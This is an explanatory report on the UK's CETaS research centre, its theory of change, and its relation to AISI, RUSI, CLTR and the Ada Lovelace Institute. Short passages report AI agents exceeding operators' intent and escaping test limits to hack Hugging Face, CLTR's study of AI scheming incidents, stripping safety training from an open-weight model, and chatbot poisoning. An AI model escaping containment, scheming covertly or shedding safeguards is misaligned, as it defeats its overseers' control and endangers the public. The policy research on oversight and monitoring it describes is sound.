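# The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS): its theory of change and its place among UK AI safety and security bodies

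## What CETaS does and how it expects research to change security policy

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a policy research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its researchers study what AI and other new technologies mean for UK security. They write mainly for the national security community: the intelligence agencies, assessment bodies, police and defence organisations, and the departments that direct them. CETaS cannot make policy, so it can only have an effect if other people read or hear about its work and act differently as a result.

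CETaS's parent, the Alan Turing Institute, is a charity. According to its *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), it began in 2015 as a data science institute and added AI to its remit in 2017. In 2024 it won £100 million of core funding over five years from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder. It has a strategic partnership with GCHQ (the signals intelligence and cyber agency), the Ministry of Defence and the defence laboratory Dstl. MI5, the domestic security service, joined the partnership more recently. The institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists CETaS under the defence and national security programme, alongside one centre for defence AI research and another for AI in cyber defence. That programme has become more important since 2025, when the government pressed for an overhaul of the institute and more work on defence.

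### Launch, mission and functions

The Turing launched CETaS in June 2022, a few months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the war influenced the launch. Two anonymous government officials wrote one of the opening papers, on Russian disinformation; another, written with the defence think tank RUSI, covered open-source intelligence. Gordon Corera of the BBC, in an article that SLPI reposted as *New UK center will help fight information war*, called the centre "government-funded" and reported that officials wanted it to build expertise outside government. Paul Killworth, the deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, told Corera that a decade or so earlier, advanced analysis of large datasets went on inside government, "behind barbed wire", but the tools had since spread to academics, journalists and citizens' groups. If much of the skill is now outside government,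 the agencies need a way to draw on it.

The centre's stated purpose at launch was to "inform UK security policy" through evidence-based, interdisciplinary research, according to techUK's launch notice, *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). By April 2026, its stated mission was to "strengthen UK security" through "pioneering research and insights", according to the Alan Turing Institute's job advertisement, *Research Associate, Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2026).

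The newer version is more ambitious. A centre informs policy if officials read and use its reports, which anyone could check by asking them. Strengthening security means making the country safer, and a research centre will rarely be able to show that its reports did that. The newer version also drops "evidence-based" and "interdisciplinary", the two words about method. An advertisement is weak evidence of a change in aims, though. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a CETaS paper published that January, still included the old mission, so the switch is either very recent or incomplete.

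The advertisement also lists three functions:

- Enabling innovation means advising the national security community on how to use AI effectively and responsibly. CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024) belongs here, since it deals with how agencies should check AI that they buy from industry.
- Assessing global threats and opportunities covers subjects such as geopolitical competition and AI-enabled disinformation. CETaS has studied how far China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cooperate on AI, work that DIGIT covered in *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?* A more recent case comes from Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, who summarised a CETaS argument that the next breakthroughs in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, will probably not come from scale alone. The UK should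 therefore prepare for hybrid and specialised systems too.
- Shaping policy takes in research on public attitudes, new frameworks and advice on changes to the law.

A single report can serve two of these functions at once. As the innovation function shows, CETaS assumes that the agencies should be using AI and asks how they can do so well.

### From a question to a change in practice

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps by which its work is supposed to produce the result it wants. The steps below are reconstructed from the job advertisement and from how CETaS researchers describe their methods and present their findings, so the wording is not CETaS's own.

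1. Government asks a question. A body with a problem commissions the research, so at least one reader is waiting for the answer. The danger lies in what nobody asks. Officials may frame the question narrowly, or steer away from answers that would embarrass them.

2. Researchers get access to practitioners. New CETaS researchers must be eligible for Security Check clearance, a level of government vetting. The centre's director, Alexander Babuta, sits on a working group with current and former GCHQ officials, a Dstl fellow and the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, as the membership list in Responsible AI UK's *Meet the Team* shows. Most academics would struggle to get such people to talk. But agencies can withdraw access as easily as they grant it, and a researcher who depends on volunteers may hear mostly from staff who already like the subject.

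3. Interviews, focus groups, literature reviews and simulated exercises turn what practitioners know into evidence. The samples are small and the interviewees anonymous, which makes the findings hard for outsiders to check.

4. CETaS publishes a report that anyone can read. This lets other researchers argue with it. It also means leaving out whatever is secret, and the secret part may be the fact on which a recommendation depends.

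5. Briefings carry the findings to people who will never read the full text. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, condensed the long assurance report into a policy brief. They were also due to present it alongside the government's head of AI assurance and an industry speaker at an event, techUK's *Assurance of third party AI systems for national security*. This step fails if the people in the room have no authority or budget to act, or if they soon change jobs.

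6. Somebody rewrites a rule, a training course or a contract. CETaS has no control over this. The change needs an owner and money, and even when it happens, an outsider will struggle to show that a report caused it, because the agencies may have had the same idea themselves.

Most university departments could manage the later steps about as well as CETaS does, but they mostly lack the commission and the access. If CETaS has an advantage, it is therefore in the first steps. There is less evidence about the final steps.

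### A worked example: AI-enriched intelligence

The clearest case to follow through the chain is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which assesses intelligence from all sources for senior decision-makers. The study examined how analysts should tell those decision-makers about "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning insights that come wholly or partly from machine learning, including large language models.

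Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key prewar judgements did not properly reflect the limits of the evidence. In response, the government created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets common standards, and analysts now use a fixed vocabulary for probability and confidence. That vocabulary had no agreed terms for some sources of uncertainty that AI introduces, such as a model's error rate or the quality of its training data.

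The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The team reviewed the literature and then spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. It also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government worked through a scenario about election security. Their material included outputs from a fictional but plausible machine-learning classifier. According to the Alan Turing Institute, nobody had run such a study before.

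The exercise produced the most interesting results because it showed officials making decisions as well as giving opinions. They scrutinised AI-derived material much harder than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted a model more to spot that something had happened than to work out why, and wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret before taking any high-stakes action. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One official admitted, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

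Sixteen people and one invented scenario are limited evidence. Hughes and colleagues warn that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. That could well explain some of the caution, since few officials want to look credulous in front of their peers. It is less likely to explain the gap in technical knowledge.

The authors firmly supported using AI. They argued that if AI tools can find patterns that analysts would otherwise miss, leaving them unused breaches the profession's own standard of comprehensive coverage. They weighed this against familiar problems: AI outputs are probabilistic, models can become less accurate as the world diverges from their training data, and many systems cannot show how they reached a result.

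Their answer to the communication problem is for the analyst to reduce many technical measures, including error rates and the origin of the training data, to the model's accuracy and its past consistency. The analyst then combines these two into a single rating of statistical confidence, which feeds into the vocabulary that analysts already use. This spares a busy minister a page of statistics, but it relies heavily on the analyst because the minister can't see what was left out.

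Six recommendations followed, most of them with a named owner:

- PHIA should write guidance on how to express AI-related uncertainty, and on when to tell decision-makers that AI played a part.
- Assessments should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail on request.
- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should work out what training analysts need.
- Decision-makers and their staff should get basic training in how AI works and how experts check it.
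- The JIO and the National Security Secretariat should coordinate short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings.
- A formal accreditation programme should hold AI systems used in intelligence analysis to minimum standards, including robustness, security and transparency.

Hughes and colleagues expected that decision-makers would ask for less assurance as they grew comfortable with AI, and that the expert briefings might eventually become unnecessary. This assumption is the weak point, because comfort comes from habit, and getting used to a model does not make it more accurate. A good track record for the models would be a better reason to stop the briefings.

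The report reached senior decision-makers. The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ signed a foreword that called it "groundbreaking". In an April 2024 UK government news release, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The release described CETaS as "independent", and in it Babuta used the same word to describe the research that the Turing would continue to provide to the intelligence community.

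Evidence of what happened next is much weaker. Dowden's statement committed the government to none of the six recommendations, and he left office later that year. In its annual report, the Alan Turing Institute quoted the same statement about the project and named no change in practice. Analysts could have changed how they write without any public announcement. In January 2026, Karner and colleagues reported that defence and security still had no authoritative, independent organisation with the legitimacy to inspect and approve AI systems. The accreditation programme therefore probably did not yet exist, at least not in a form that served the whole sector.

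The 2024 assurance report has had a more visible effect. It centres on a "system card", a template on which suppliers and customers record a system's legal, security, performance and ethical properties. The government includes the method in its public portfolio of AI assurance techniques, under the entry *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*. The entry also warns that the method demands expertise and that suppliers may not want to share information. The listing shows that officials thought the method worth passing on, but not that any agency fills in the cards. Karner and colleagues were told that national security bodies use model cards and standard sets of questions, which sounds much like the CETaS proposal. But one interviewee said this work had grown rapidly over the previous five years, so some of the influence may have run from the agencies to CETaS.

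### The academic side

Douglas Gurr, who chairs the Turing, has written that the institute's portfolio should "bridge the gap between research and real-world deployment". He was referring to the Turing as a whole, but CETaS also has its own ties to universities. Some are loose. The University of Aberdeen's *Join the CETaS network* invited students and researchers to sign up for free to receive news and workshop invitations. Two recent projects involved universities more closely, and in one of them CETaS wanted to change universities as well as other organisations.

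That project was an April 2025 report, led by CETaS and co-written by Cardiff University academics, on protecting UK AI research from hostile states. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the states of concern. They might want the technology itself or the sensitive datasets behind it, which could give them insight into defence planning. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) reports that awareness of the risk varied across universities and that academics had little incentive to follow the existing guidance. Their careers depend on publishing, whereas checking a foreign partner takes time, and they must do it without a clear view of the threat.

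The 13 recommendations address the lack of both information and incentive. *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*, by Say, gives a fuller list. The government would issue regular guidance on which foreign institutions carry high risk, and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on protective security, would declassify case studies of threats it had stopped. Universities would have to give new staff and postgraduate researchers NPSA-accredited training before they could receive grants. They would also share a central store of due diligence on partners.

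Tying training to grants is probably the strongest of these ideas, because it acts directly on the incentive. The proposal for a standard risk assessment before publication, across the major AI journals and publishing houses, looks weaker. It would require academics to foresee how others might misuse their work, which the same report found they struggle to do. Much AI research also appears first as preprints or conference papers, which a rule for journals would miss. Megan Hughes, the lead author, accepted that the measures had to be balanced against academic freedom. That balance will depend largely on how many projects count as "high-risk".

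The other CETaS project studied the market for AI assurance in defence and security. Assurance here means checking, and then showing others, that an AI system does what its makers claim, stays within the law and suits its setting. Imperial College London's Centre for Sectoral Economic Performance, which studies how to make UK industries more competitive, supported the research. In *CSEP Cross-Institutional Partnerships*, Imperial presented economic growth and AI safety as goals that reinforce each other. Karner and colleagues cite estimates that assurance added about £1 billion to the UK economy in 2024 and could add £18.8 billion a year by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall.

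Between August and October 2025 the team reviewed government guidance and held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. They found that the intelligence agencies, defence and the police were quite different customers. The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when hardly any outside firms offered assurance, so they built their own methods and still do most of the work in-house. Defence had "pockets of excellence" but too few skilled staff. The police were mostly at an early stage and bought in help. For live facial recognition they used the National Physical Laboratory, which passed the testing to a private company.

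Suppliers and buyers both faced obstacles. Suppliers could not see the data or the uses they were supposed to test for, and short contracts gave them little reason to invest. Buyers had no certification scheme to help them tell good suppliers from bad ones, and defence procurement moved far too slowly. An official said that if the ministry bought models the way it buys tanks, "you'll get one model a decade". The paper's proposals include certifying suppliers, signing multi-year partnerships and trying outside testers first on low-risk systems.

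Fifteen interviews across three sectors are too few to settle much, and the favourable verdict on the intelligence agencies relies on a single interviewee. The findings are also slightly at odds with the aim of growing a market, because the customers with the most experience of assurance buy the least of it. Some officials distrusted any process that happened entirely "outside of Crown control". Others doubted that vendors could assess their own products impartially, which supports using independent testers. This evidence suggests that demand for outside assurance is more likely to come from defence and the police, which lack the staff to do all the checking themselves.

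## What the AI Security Institute, RUSI, CLTR and the Ada Lovelace Institute each do

CETaS works alongside several other UK bodies that study the risks of AI. These four are the most relevant:

| | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Ada Lovelace Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Part of central government | Registered charity | Non-profit think tank | Part of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity |
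| Main funder | Taxpayers | A mix of governments, foundations, companies and members | Mostly philanthropic donors | The Nuffield Foundation |
| Main question | What can the most capable models do, and how can people control them? | How are threats and technology changing defence and security? | How should governments prepare for extreme risks? | How do data and AI affect people and society? |
| Method | Technical tests and experiments | Interviews, workshops and policy papers | Policy research and direct advice to officials | Surveys, public deliberation and legal research |
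| Access to models or classified work | Unreleased models, if companies agree; close ties to the intelligence agencies | No special access to models; some projects with the agencies | No known special access | No known special access |

### AISI: testing models before release

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models, often before their developers release them. The government set it up in November 2023. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has scrapped. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works across the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government promised AISI an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious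 plan for AI* (2026).

The argument for AISI is that a government shouldn't have to rely on AI companies to find out what their models can do. Companies have commercial reasons to describe their products favourably, and most outside researchers can only test a model after its public release. AISI can test models before release and run the same tests on successive models. This testing produced a finding that CETaS could not have reached through interviews. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that, since late 2024, the best models had been able to handle cyber tasks twice as long with every five months that passed, and do so reliably. Most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

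Early testing can also change a model directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A developer can fix such a flaw within weeks, without waiting for officials to rewrite guidance. But the testing itself carries some risk. Narayan listed AISI among the organisations that reported AI agents going beyond what their operators intended over the summer of 2026.

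AISI's access to models is fragile because it has no legal power to compel companies to share them. In September 2026, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Pre-release tests are only useful in the short period before release, and a badly timed delay of that length could use up all of it.

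The think tank IPPR treats the episode as a warning about dependence. *Locked in* (November 2026), by Roa Powell and colleagues, argues that the UK is unlikely to control any critical part of the AI supply chain alone, and should pool its capabilities with other middle powers so that the group becomes too useful to cut off.

MPs have looked for a remedy in law. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Her letter appears in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Two months later, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a different group of MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. These included the lack of:

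- statutory powers for access to models
- independent verification of companies' safety claims
- mandatory reporting of incidents
- a power to restrict or halt deployment.

The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so a company does not have to act when AISI thinks a model is less safe than the company does. The power to halt deployment is therefore at least as important as the power to demand access, because without it AISI could discover a serious danger and be unable to stop the release.

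A UK law would only partly solve the access problem. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that wanted British customers would probably comply. But the September request came from the companies' own government, and the committee noted that most leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China, beyond UK jurisdiction. If the US government ordered a lab to hold a model back, the lab would presumably obey and release it late in Britain or not at all.

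The arrangement remains voluntary for now. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. They propose that it support the UK market in AI assurance. Its free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry standard. AISI could also help set requirements for domestic firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could then certify firms that met those requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that AISI lead research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They warn against spreading its technical staff too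 thinly, and accept that the assurance role would need a political decision to widen its remit.

The assurance proposal would help fill the gap in certification that Knack and colleagues identified in CETaS's January 2026 paper on the defence and security market. It is a sensible hedge, but probably a poor substitute for access to models. AISI's advice on testing is credible because its staff have tested models that nobody else outside the labs has seen. After a few years without that experience, they would know little more than staff at a good private firm.

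AISI has also changed its leaders quickly. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, on an interim basis. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* read this as confirming a focus on national security, some months after AISI had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete took over and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported. De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who helped to set AISI up. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time post at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This much turnover is a risk when access depends on goodwill, because some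 of that goodwill is likely to be personal.

The new leaders can get the prime minister's attention. On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Andy Burnham about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, with much uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee have endorsed a CETaS report, but there is no public sign that it prompted a prime minister to speak within a day.

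CETaS has more freedom in other respects. It can study the people and institutions that use AI, as it did when it watched senior officials struggle with a fictional classifier. It can also recommend changes to the law or criticise a department's procurement in public, which civil servants at AISI would find awkward. Because it doesn't rely on the labs for access, it has less to lose by annoying them, although it needs to stay on good terms with the agencies.

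CETaS and AISI increasingly work on the same subjects. CETaS's April 2026 report on frontier AI, which Horton covered, dealt with the technology that AISI tests. CETaS researchers also meet government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technical trends, and used those meetings to choose the centre's themes for 2026. The meetings help show where the technology may be heading, but they can't establish what an unreleased model can do. It is surprising that CETaS and AISI do not appear to have published anything together, since evidence from these meetings would complement AISI's test results well.

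### RUSI: the closest in method

Like CETaS researchers, RUSI researchers talk to officials and practitioners, hold workshops and publish policy papers. RUSI's advantage is its wider range of subjects, since AI is rarely the whole of a security problem. A fraud gang that uses a chatbot, for example, also needs bank accounts, phone lines and somewhere to work. RUSI already studies organised crime, policing and foreign states, so it is well placed to judge how much difference the chatbot makes.

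CETaS seems to have taken some of its approach from RUSI. Alexander Babuta was a research fellow there and led a GCHQ-sponsored project on AI and national security in 2019–20, according to RUSI's *Alexander Babuta*. He wrote the resulting paper, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020), with Marion Oswald and Ardi Janjeva, and all three later wrote for CETaS. In the paper, they expected AI to help analysts sort through information but found no use in which it could replace human judgement. CETaS's 2024 study of AI-enriched intelligence, which GCHQ co-commissioned, started from much the same position.

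Babuta left RUSI in February 2021 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, and later moved to the Turing, where he became director of CETaS. His current post is harder to confirm. DGI's *Alexander Babuta*, a speaker biography for a February 2026 defence conference, lists him as the Turing's theme lead for national security and technology policy, but that title probably predates his time as director, and the organisers may have reused an old text.

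An undated RUSI profile, *George Balston*, describes him as an associate fellow of RUSI and deputy director of the Turing's defence and security programme, though he may since have changed jobs. He also led a joint Turing–RUSI project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing all of it. The institutions' best-known joint work, *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security*, recommends how the security community should use publicly available information. techUK announced it alongside the launch of CETaS in June 2022. Publishing with an established institute was a good way for CETaS to start, since it had no record of its own.

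More recently, in September 2026, Balston wrote *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a RUSI commentary on models whose developers publish the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Balston cites researchers who stripped the safety training from a small Meta model in about five minutes, for less than a dollar. He also describes a review of the public documentation of five companies that host open-weight models for customers, which found that none documented a compulsory safety filter on all inputs and outputs.

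Balston wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to these models before criminals routinely use them for serious crime. Investigatory powers are the legal powers that police and intelligence agencies use to intercept communications and obtain data. Investigators can ask a company for records when a suspect uses a model on its servers, but there may be no company with records to request if the suspect runs the model on their own machine.

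Hardware costs limit this problem for now. Balston estimates that the hardware for a leading open-weight model would cost at least £220,000 to buy or £31,000 a month to rent, so most criminals will presumably use a hosting company, which investigators can approach. He also acknowledges that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. But the law usually changes slowly, and open models are improving fast. AISI found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's measurement shows how urgent the question is, and Balston's commentary identifies the law that needs attention. CETaS could just as easily have published the commentary, which links to its report on AI sovereignty.

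RUSI has also questioned the security community's growing control over AI. Its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that a narrow group is deciding who may use frontier models, on national security grounds and on terms that outsiders cannot see. It expects the results to include fragmentation, exclusion and capture. AISI's 17 days without access fit this description fairly well, but AISI could hardly make the complaint itself while it was trying to regain access.

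### CLTR: starting from extreme risks

CLTR works on risks, mainly from AI and biology, that could cause national or global harm. Ministers have little reason to spend time or money on a disaster that will probably not happen before the next election, and no single department is responsible for all the ways advanced AI could go wrong. CLTR tries to make up for this by taking specific proposals directly to officials and MPs. Even one proposal that prevented a catastrophe or made it less severe would justify a great deal of work that came to nothing.

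CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises its early evidence to a Commons inquiry, which set out its general approach. CLTR argued that regulators would need outside expertise to help them find gaps, that some rules would have to cut across sectors and anticipate new capabilities, and that the UK would have to work with other countries on shared risks.

CLTR's later work is more specific. In 2024 it called for a national system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government would learn of failures without relying on the news. The committee's 2026 list of gaps includes the lack of mandatory incident reporting. This doesn't show that CLTR persuaded anyone, since the summer's incidents alone had already made the need for reporting clear, but CLTR had identified the problem two years earlier.

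CLTR's main difficulty is evidence, because nobody can estimate the odds of an unprecedented disaster from past cases. Its *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), funded by AISI, looks for earlier signs in conversations that users posted on X. It searched for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its user or developer does not share, and found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose about fivefold, but more people were also using AI agents and posting about them over the same period, which may explain part of the rise. Posts on X are also a skewed sample. Still, the method could pick up behaviour that laboratory tests miss, and it doesn't need permission from the AI labs.

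CLTR's clearest link with CETaS is a 2023 guide to AI risk for UK policymakers, which the two wrote with other researchers. Their collaboration suggests that a centre close to the agencies and a think tank concerned with catastrophic risk can agree on a good deal.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute: starting from the people affected

The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018, and the Turing, which hosts CETaS, was one of its founding partners. CETaS usually starts with a problem that an official has, whereas Ada starts with the people on whom a technology is used, such as benefit claimants, patients or pedestrians passing a police camera. These people often had no say in the decision to use it and may not know about it. The public may reject a system even if it meets its specification, and this is hard to discover without asking them.

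The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have surveyed the public about AI twice. In the first survey, *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2023), they asked more than 4,000 adults in Britain about 17 uses of AI. Opinions depended so heavily on the use that any single figure for "trust in AI" is close to meaningless. People saw clear benefits in using AI to detect cancer, and worried much more about driverless cars and autonomous weapons.

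The second survey, published in March 2025, covered 3,513 people across the UK. Laws and regulation would make 72% of them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first survey, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That is roughly the power to halt deployment that the Commons committee found missing in 2026. Respondents gave up nothing by supporting it, however, and fewer might do so if the question mentioned losing a useful product or paying more for it.

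The Turing's contribution to these surveys came from its public policy researchers, and CETaS led neither. CETaS has studied public opinion separately, in *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (2025), which combined a survey of about 3,500 adults with a citizens' panel of 33. More people supported than opposed the agencies' processing of personal data, even when the data were sensitive. But most also said they knew little about what the agencies do, so the support may be shallow, and a scandal could change it quickly. The panel helps because its members had time to learn about the subject and debate it before giving a view, though 33 people cannot represent the country.

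The two projects used samples of similar size for different purposes. CETaS asked how intrusive people find it when agencies process their data, and whether it matters if a machine or a person examines the data. An agency that must judge whether an operation is proportionate can use the answers directly. Ada and the Turing asked about many parts of life and about the rules people want, which is more useful to a legislator.

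The same difference appears in work on facial recognition. Knack and colleagues examined who tests the police's live systems as part of a study of how the assurance market could grow. In *An Eye on the Future* (2025), Ada argued that the UK's rules on biometric technologies, which identify or classify people by their bodies or behaviour, were fragmented and inadequate. It proposed a single legal framework with an independent regulator. A laboratory can tell a police force how often its cameras misidentify people and whether some groups are misidentified more often, but greater accuracy doesn't settle whether the force should scan a shopping street at all.

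## Whether present misuse or frontier risk should come first

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as by committing fraud, hacking or making child abuse imagery. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm that the most capable models could cause or enable, including loss of human control over them. Most of CETaS's work on AI threats concerns misuse, while CLTR starts from extreme risks and AISI tests frontier models. Officials have limited time and money for either, so it matters which they put first.

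### The 2023 framework

In August 2023, three months before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, CETaS and CLTR published a paper that tried to avoid the choice. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, sorted risks by when they arise in the life of an AI system:

- Design, training and testing: developers may train a model on private data or leave it poorly secured. The model may also acquire dangerous abilities, or pursue goals that its designers did not intend.
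- Deployment and use: systems may cause accidents, or criminals may exploit them. A public body may also adopt a system built for advertising, where mistakes are cheap, and use it for decisions where they are not.
- Longer-term diffusion: AI may cost people their jobs, entrench bias, pollute public debate or set off arms races, even if no single system fails.

At each stage, policymakers had three goals: to see what was happening, to promote good practice, and to create incentives and enforce rules. The goals build on one another, since a regulator that doesn't know what developers are doing will struggle to say what they should do differently.

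Take a model that is good at hacking. The paper's proposals would apply to it roughly as follows:

| Stage | How the risk arises | Visibility | Good practice | Incentives and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | The model learns to exploit software flaws | Developers share information with government, and outside auditors test for dangerous abilities | Standards say which safety tests a model should pass | Government registers or licenses developers |
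| Deployment and use | Criminals use the model to break into systems | A shared database records incidents, and companies reward outsiders who report flaws | Developers run checks before release and monitor use afterwards | Victims can sue developers |
| Longer-term diffusion | Rival states race to build better hacking tools | Officials track AI progress abroad | Competition law lets companies cooperate on safety | Ministers can block foreign takeovers of sensitive firms |

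Janjeva and colleagues did not try to compare these risks. AI experts disagreed about which mattered most, and Janjeva's team feared that waiting for agreement would stall useful measures and let the most vocal people, often from industry, set the agenda. They also thought that the same measures could reduce several risks. A good incident database, for example, would record both a voice-cloning fraud and an AI agent that had escaped its operator's control.

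That is a good argument for cheap measures with many uses. It is less useful to a minister who can afford more fraud investigators or more model testers, but not both. Leaving the risks unranked presumably also made it easier for two organisations with different priorities to sign the same paper.

The paper favoured acting as close to the source of a risk as possible. Health regulators can deal with a medical AI system because they know what it is for. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so if such models kept improving quickly, some controls would have to apply while companies were developing and first releasing them. This argument has held up, because the models have kept improving quickly.

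The paper also proposed "red lines" to keep autonomous agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of tasks towards a goal) out of parts of critical infrastructure. It named power supply and the nuclear deterrent as functions that humans must control. An operator can follow such a rule without predicting how AI will develop. But someone would have to decide which functions it covers, since an agent could safely do much of a power company's routine paperwork. AISI now lists high-stakes decisions by AI in critical infrastructure among the emerging risks that motivate its societal resilience team, which monitors how organisations deploy frontier systems. The government seems to be monitoring such uses more than forbidding them.

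The UK has at least partly adopted some of the paper's other ideas. AISI does much of the work the paper proposed for outside auditors, but only with the companies' consent. The paper also proposed an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to build agreement on the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries commissioned after the 2023 summit according to the House of Lords Library, does part of that job. The UK has made less progress on the compulsory measures. In November 2026, MPs still counted mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of safety claims among the UK's gaps. The paper deserves little credit for AISI, because the government taskforce that became AISI already existed when the paper was published.

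### What CETaS has found about misuse

CETaS's broadest study of misuse, *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, followed in December 2023. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 50 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society between June and September, held a workshop on terrorism, and tried out AI agents in two technical case studies. The interviews record what informed people expected in mid-2023, but can't show how often any of it happened.

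CETaS researchers concluded that generative AI mostly made existing crimes faster and larger. Fraudsters could write more convincing messages and clone voices. Police would find it harder to tell AI-generated child abuse images from photographs, so they might overlook a real victim or spend scarce time on a child whom nobody had physically abused. Chemical and biological weapons seemed a more distant worry, because a low-skilled attacker with instructions from a chatbot would still be a long way from making a lethal substance.

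An AI model's errors do much less harm to attackers than to defenders. A fraudster can discard nine clumsy emails and send the tenth, but one bad output could cause a serious security breach at an intelligence agency. Criminals can therefore use a new model before the agencies can trust it.

The interviewees mentioned disinformation more than any other risk, and CETaS later compared this fear with real elections. TechInformed reported that, before the 2024 UK general election, CETaS researchers had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. They found more viral AI disinformation in that year's US presidential campaign, though still a moderate amount, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. They had no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result in the US or in any of the earlier elections they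 studied.

Disinformation may have effects that researchers cannot measure. Researchers outside the social media companies can rarely see who viewed a fake video, let alone whether it changed anyone's vote. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) reported CETaS's call for a rule requiring platforms to share data on harmful disinformation campaigns, which would help to establish whether these campaigns have an effect.

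By November 2025 the threats had changed. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) described financial scams that exploited elections, attempts to reduce turnout, and attacks that fed false data to chatbots. Some political parties were making these threats worse. A search for altered election results would miss much of this, because a voter who loses money to a deepfake of a candidate is harmed even if the result is unaffected.

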